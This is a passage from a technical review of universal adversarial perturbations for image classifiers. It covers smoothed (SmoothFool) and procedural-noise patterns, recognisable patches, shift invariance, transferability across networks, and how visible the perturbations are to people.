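Dabouei and colleagues computed universal patterns on VGG-16 from 10,000 images with a budget of 10 and tested them on five networks. The table gives the fooling ratios in percent, and the last column is the average for the four networks other than VGG-16.

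| Blur width σ | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-V3 | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no blur) | 78.3 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| 1 | 79.6 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 82.2 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
| 10 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 63.8 |

A Gaussian blur of width 10 reduces a wave that repeats every 20 pixels to about 1% of its height. The pattern in the last row should therefore contain almost no fine detail, yet it fooled VGG-16 on 84.5% of images. Zhang and colleagues' high-pass pattern fooled the same architecture on 92.3%. A universal perturbation for VGG-16 evidently needs neither the highest nor the lowest frequencies. The two patterns come from different algorithms, so the eight-point gap does not measure how much smoothness lowers the fooling rate.

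Blurring surprisingly raised the white-box ratio, even though every smooth pattern within the budget was also available to the unblurred algorithm. Without blurring, the DeepFool loop must therefore have stopped well short of the best possible pattern, as the ratios of 94% to 98% from newer methods also indicate. Blurring may help because blurred steps agree more from image to image and so cancel less.

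Part of the gain may also come from the set-up. The unblurred figures for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 are identical to those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so Dabouei and colleagues may have copied them or reused the published pattern. The smooth runs had a target fooling ratio of 90% on the training images, and a different stopping point could change the result. Running the SmoothFool code with a blur width close to zero would give a cleaner baseline.

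Smoothing also adds computation, since every round of SmoothFool contains a complete DeepFool search. It changes the texture of the pattern but does not remove the main source of computation in the original algorithm.

### Procedural noise

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) generate patterns from formulas that graphics programmers use to draw natural-looking textures. They chose these formulas because the resulting patterns look like known universal perturbations. Generating a pattern requires no gradients, training images or access to the network.

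For Perlin noise, the program assigns random slopes to the points of a coarse grid and interpolates smoothly between them. It sums as many as four such layers, at increasingly fine scales, to get a value S at each pixel. It then replaces S with sin(2πφS), which turns gradual changes into bands.

The parameter φ controls how close together the bands are. If two nearby pixels have S = 0.100 and S = 0.125, then φ = 1 gives them values of 0.59 and 0.71, while φ = 10 gives them 0 and 1. Raising φ therefore makes the pattern rougher without changing the underlying noise.

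Gabor noise consists of copies of a small striped patch placed at random points. Each patch is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, so its stripes fade towards the edge. The attacker sets the patch's width, the spacing and direction of the stripes, and the number of directions to combine.

On 5,000 ImageNet validation images, randomly chosen patterns of this kind fooled the networks on more than half of the images on average, and the best single patterns reached about 90%. Co and colleagues used a different budget and a largely different set of networks, so these rates are not directly comparable to results at a budget of 10. The patterns fooled the networks far more often than random noise of the same l-infinity norm, which indicates that their texture matters as well as their size.

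Each formula has only four parameters, so an attacker who can query the target can search over those instead of more than 100,000 pixel values. Co and colleagues call a pattern "high-frequency" when its edges are close together. This is related to Fourier frequency but not the same, because even a single sharp edge contains high-frequency waves.

### Recognisable patches and shifted patterns

Some universal perturbations contain shapes that people can recognise. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* tests whether these shapes make the attack succeed, using targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad categories. The budgets were 8 for the l-infinity norm and 1,530 for the l2 norm, on a 0 to 255 pixel scale.

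To test semantic locality, the researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a pattern and added each one separately to the test images. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target, such as a bird's head. For l2 patterns, they scaled all patches to the same l2 norm so that differences in perturbation size would not explain the results. The resemblance was judged by eye, and ratings from people who did not know the success rates would make the finding more convincing.

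The choice of norm affected the regions around the recognisable shapes. Under l2, all changes share one budget, so the optimiser leaves unhelpful regions nearly empty. Under l-infinity, each pixel has its own limit, which encourages texture across the whole image, even where it adds little, and a strong texture filled these regions. This texture has some use, because success fell when the researchers erased the weak patches or replaced them with copies of the strongest one.

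The number of training images mattered too. Recognisable shapes became obvious only when the researchers computed a pattern from about 64 images or more.

Researchers tested spatial invariance by shifting the patterns in steps of four pixels, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect after shifts of various sizes, but single-image perturbations did no better than the chance rate of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels.

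A perturbation v that fools the network on almost every photograph should also work on a photograph shifted five pixels to the right, since that is still an ordinary photograph. Shifting the perturbed image back gives the original photograph plus a copy of v shifted five pixels to the left. If the network ignores such small shifts, its answer stays the same, so the shifted copy of v also fools it on the original photograph.

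The argument does not require the perturbation v to be smooth. For example, shifting a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its own negative, but it could still fool a network that responds to the texture wherever it appears.

### Do smoother patterns transfer better?

Dabouei and colleagues argue that smooth patterns depend less on exact pixel positions and should therefore transfer better. Their universal results partly support this. Average transfer rose 5.2 points as the blur width went from 0 to 5, then stopped rising. Between widths of 5 and 10, transfer fell on three networks and rose only on Inception-V3.

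However, the white-box ratio on VGG-16 also rose, by 3.9 points at a width of 5 and 6.2 points at a width of 10, so most of the gain in transfer could come from the pattern being stronger overall.

Their single-image tests have a similar problem. With every perturbation scaled to a largest change of 16, blurring with a width of 10 raised VGG-16-to-ResNet-101 transfer from 12.6% to 20.7%. Blurring flattens isolated peaks, so after this scaling a smooth perturbation probably has a greater Euclidean length than an unblurred one. A fair test would match both the largest change and the Euclidean length.

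Comparisons between surrogates fit the same idea but are weaker evidence. The coarse VGG patterns transferred best in 2017, even excluding transfer between the two VGG networks, but GoogLeNet was later a good surrogate for DM-UAP. The surrogate and the algorithm vary along with the texture, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of smoothness.

Recognisable shapes do not guarantee good transfer either. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, targeted universal perturbations from one ResNet-18 transferred less well to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16 than single-image perturbations did. The comparison included only images that had fooled the first network, so the gap is not explained by the universal perturbations' lower white-box success.

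Smoothing a universal pattern therefore probably helps it transfer somewhat, at least when the pattern is computed on VGG-16 with the DeepFool loop. It is unclear whether smoothing would also help the newer gradient methods, whose patterns already transfer better.

### Are smoother patterns harder to see?

Researchers disagree about whether smooth perturbations are harder to see. Dabouei and colleagues consider them less noticeable than noisy ones of the same size and suggest that an attacker could pass them off as shadows. Zhang and colleagues describe their high-pass patterns as less visible than ordinary universal perturbations.

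Both could be right, because human vision is most sensitive to medium frequencies. On a screen where one degree of the visual field covers 45 pixels, a pixel-sized checkerboard has more than 20 cycles per degree and is hard to see. Waves that repeat every ten pixels have 4.5 cycles per degree, close to the most visible range. A single wave across the whole image is also hard to notice. Moving closer to the screen or enlarging the image makes the fine pattern easier to see.

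How visible a perturbation is also depends on the photograph. A fine texture shows up more clearly against a plain sky than against leaves, while a broad change in shade may stand out on a white wall. Total variation and high-frequency energy are computed from the perturbation alone, so neither can replace a test in which people try to tell perturbed photographs from clean ones at a fixed viewing distance.

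Visibility also depends on how much of the budget the attacker uses. Dabouei and colleagues point out that an attacker who disguises a pattern as a shadow can make larger changes, because the attack no longer depends on people failing to notice the pattern. Such a pattern might work well in practice, but it would not be comparable with patterns at a budget of 10.
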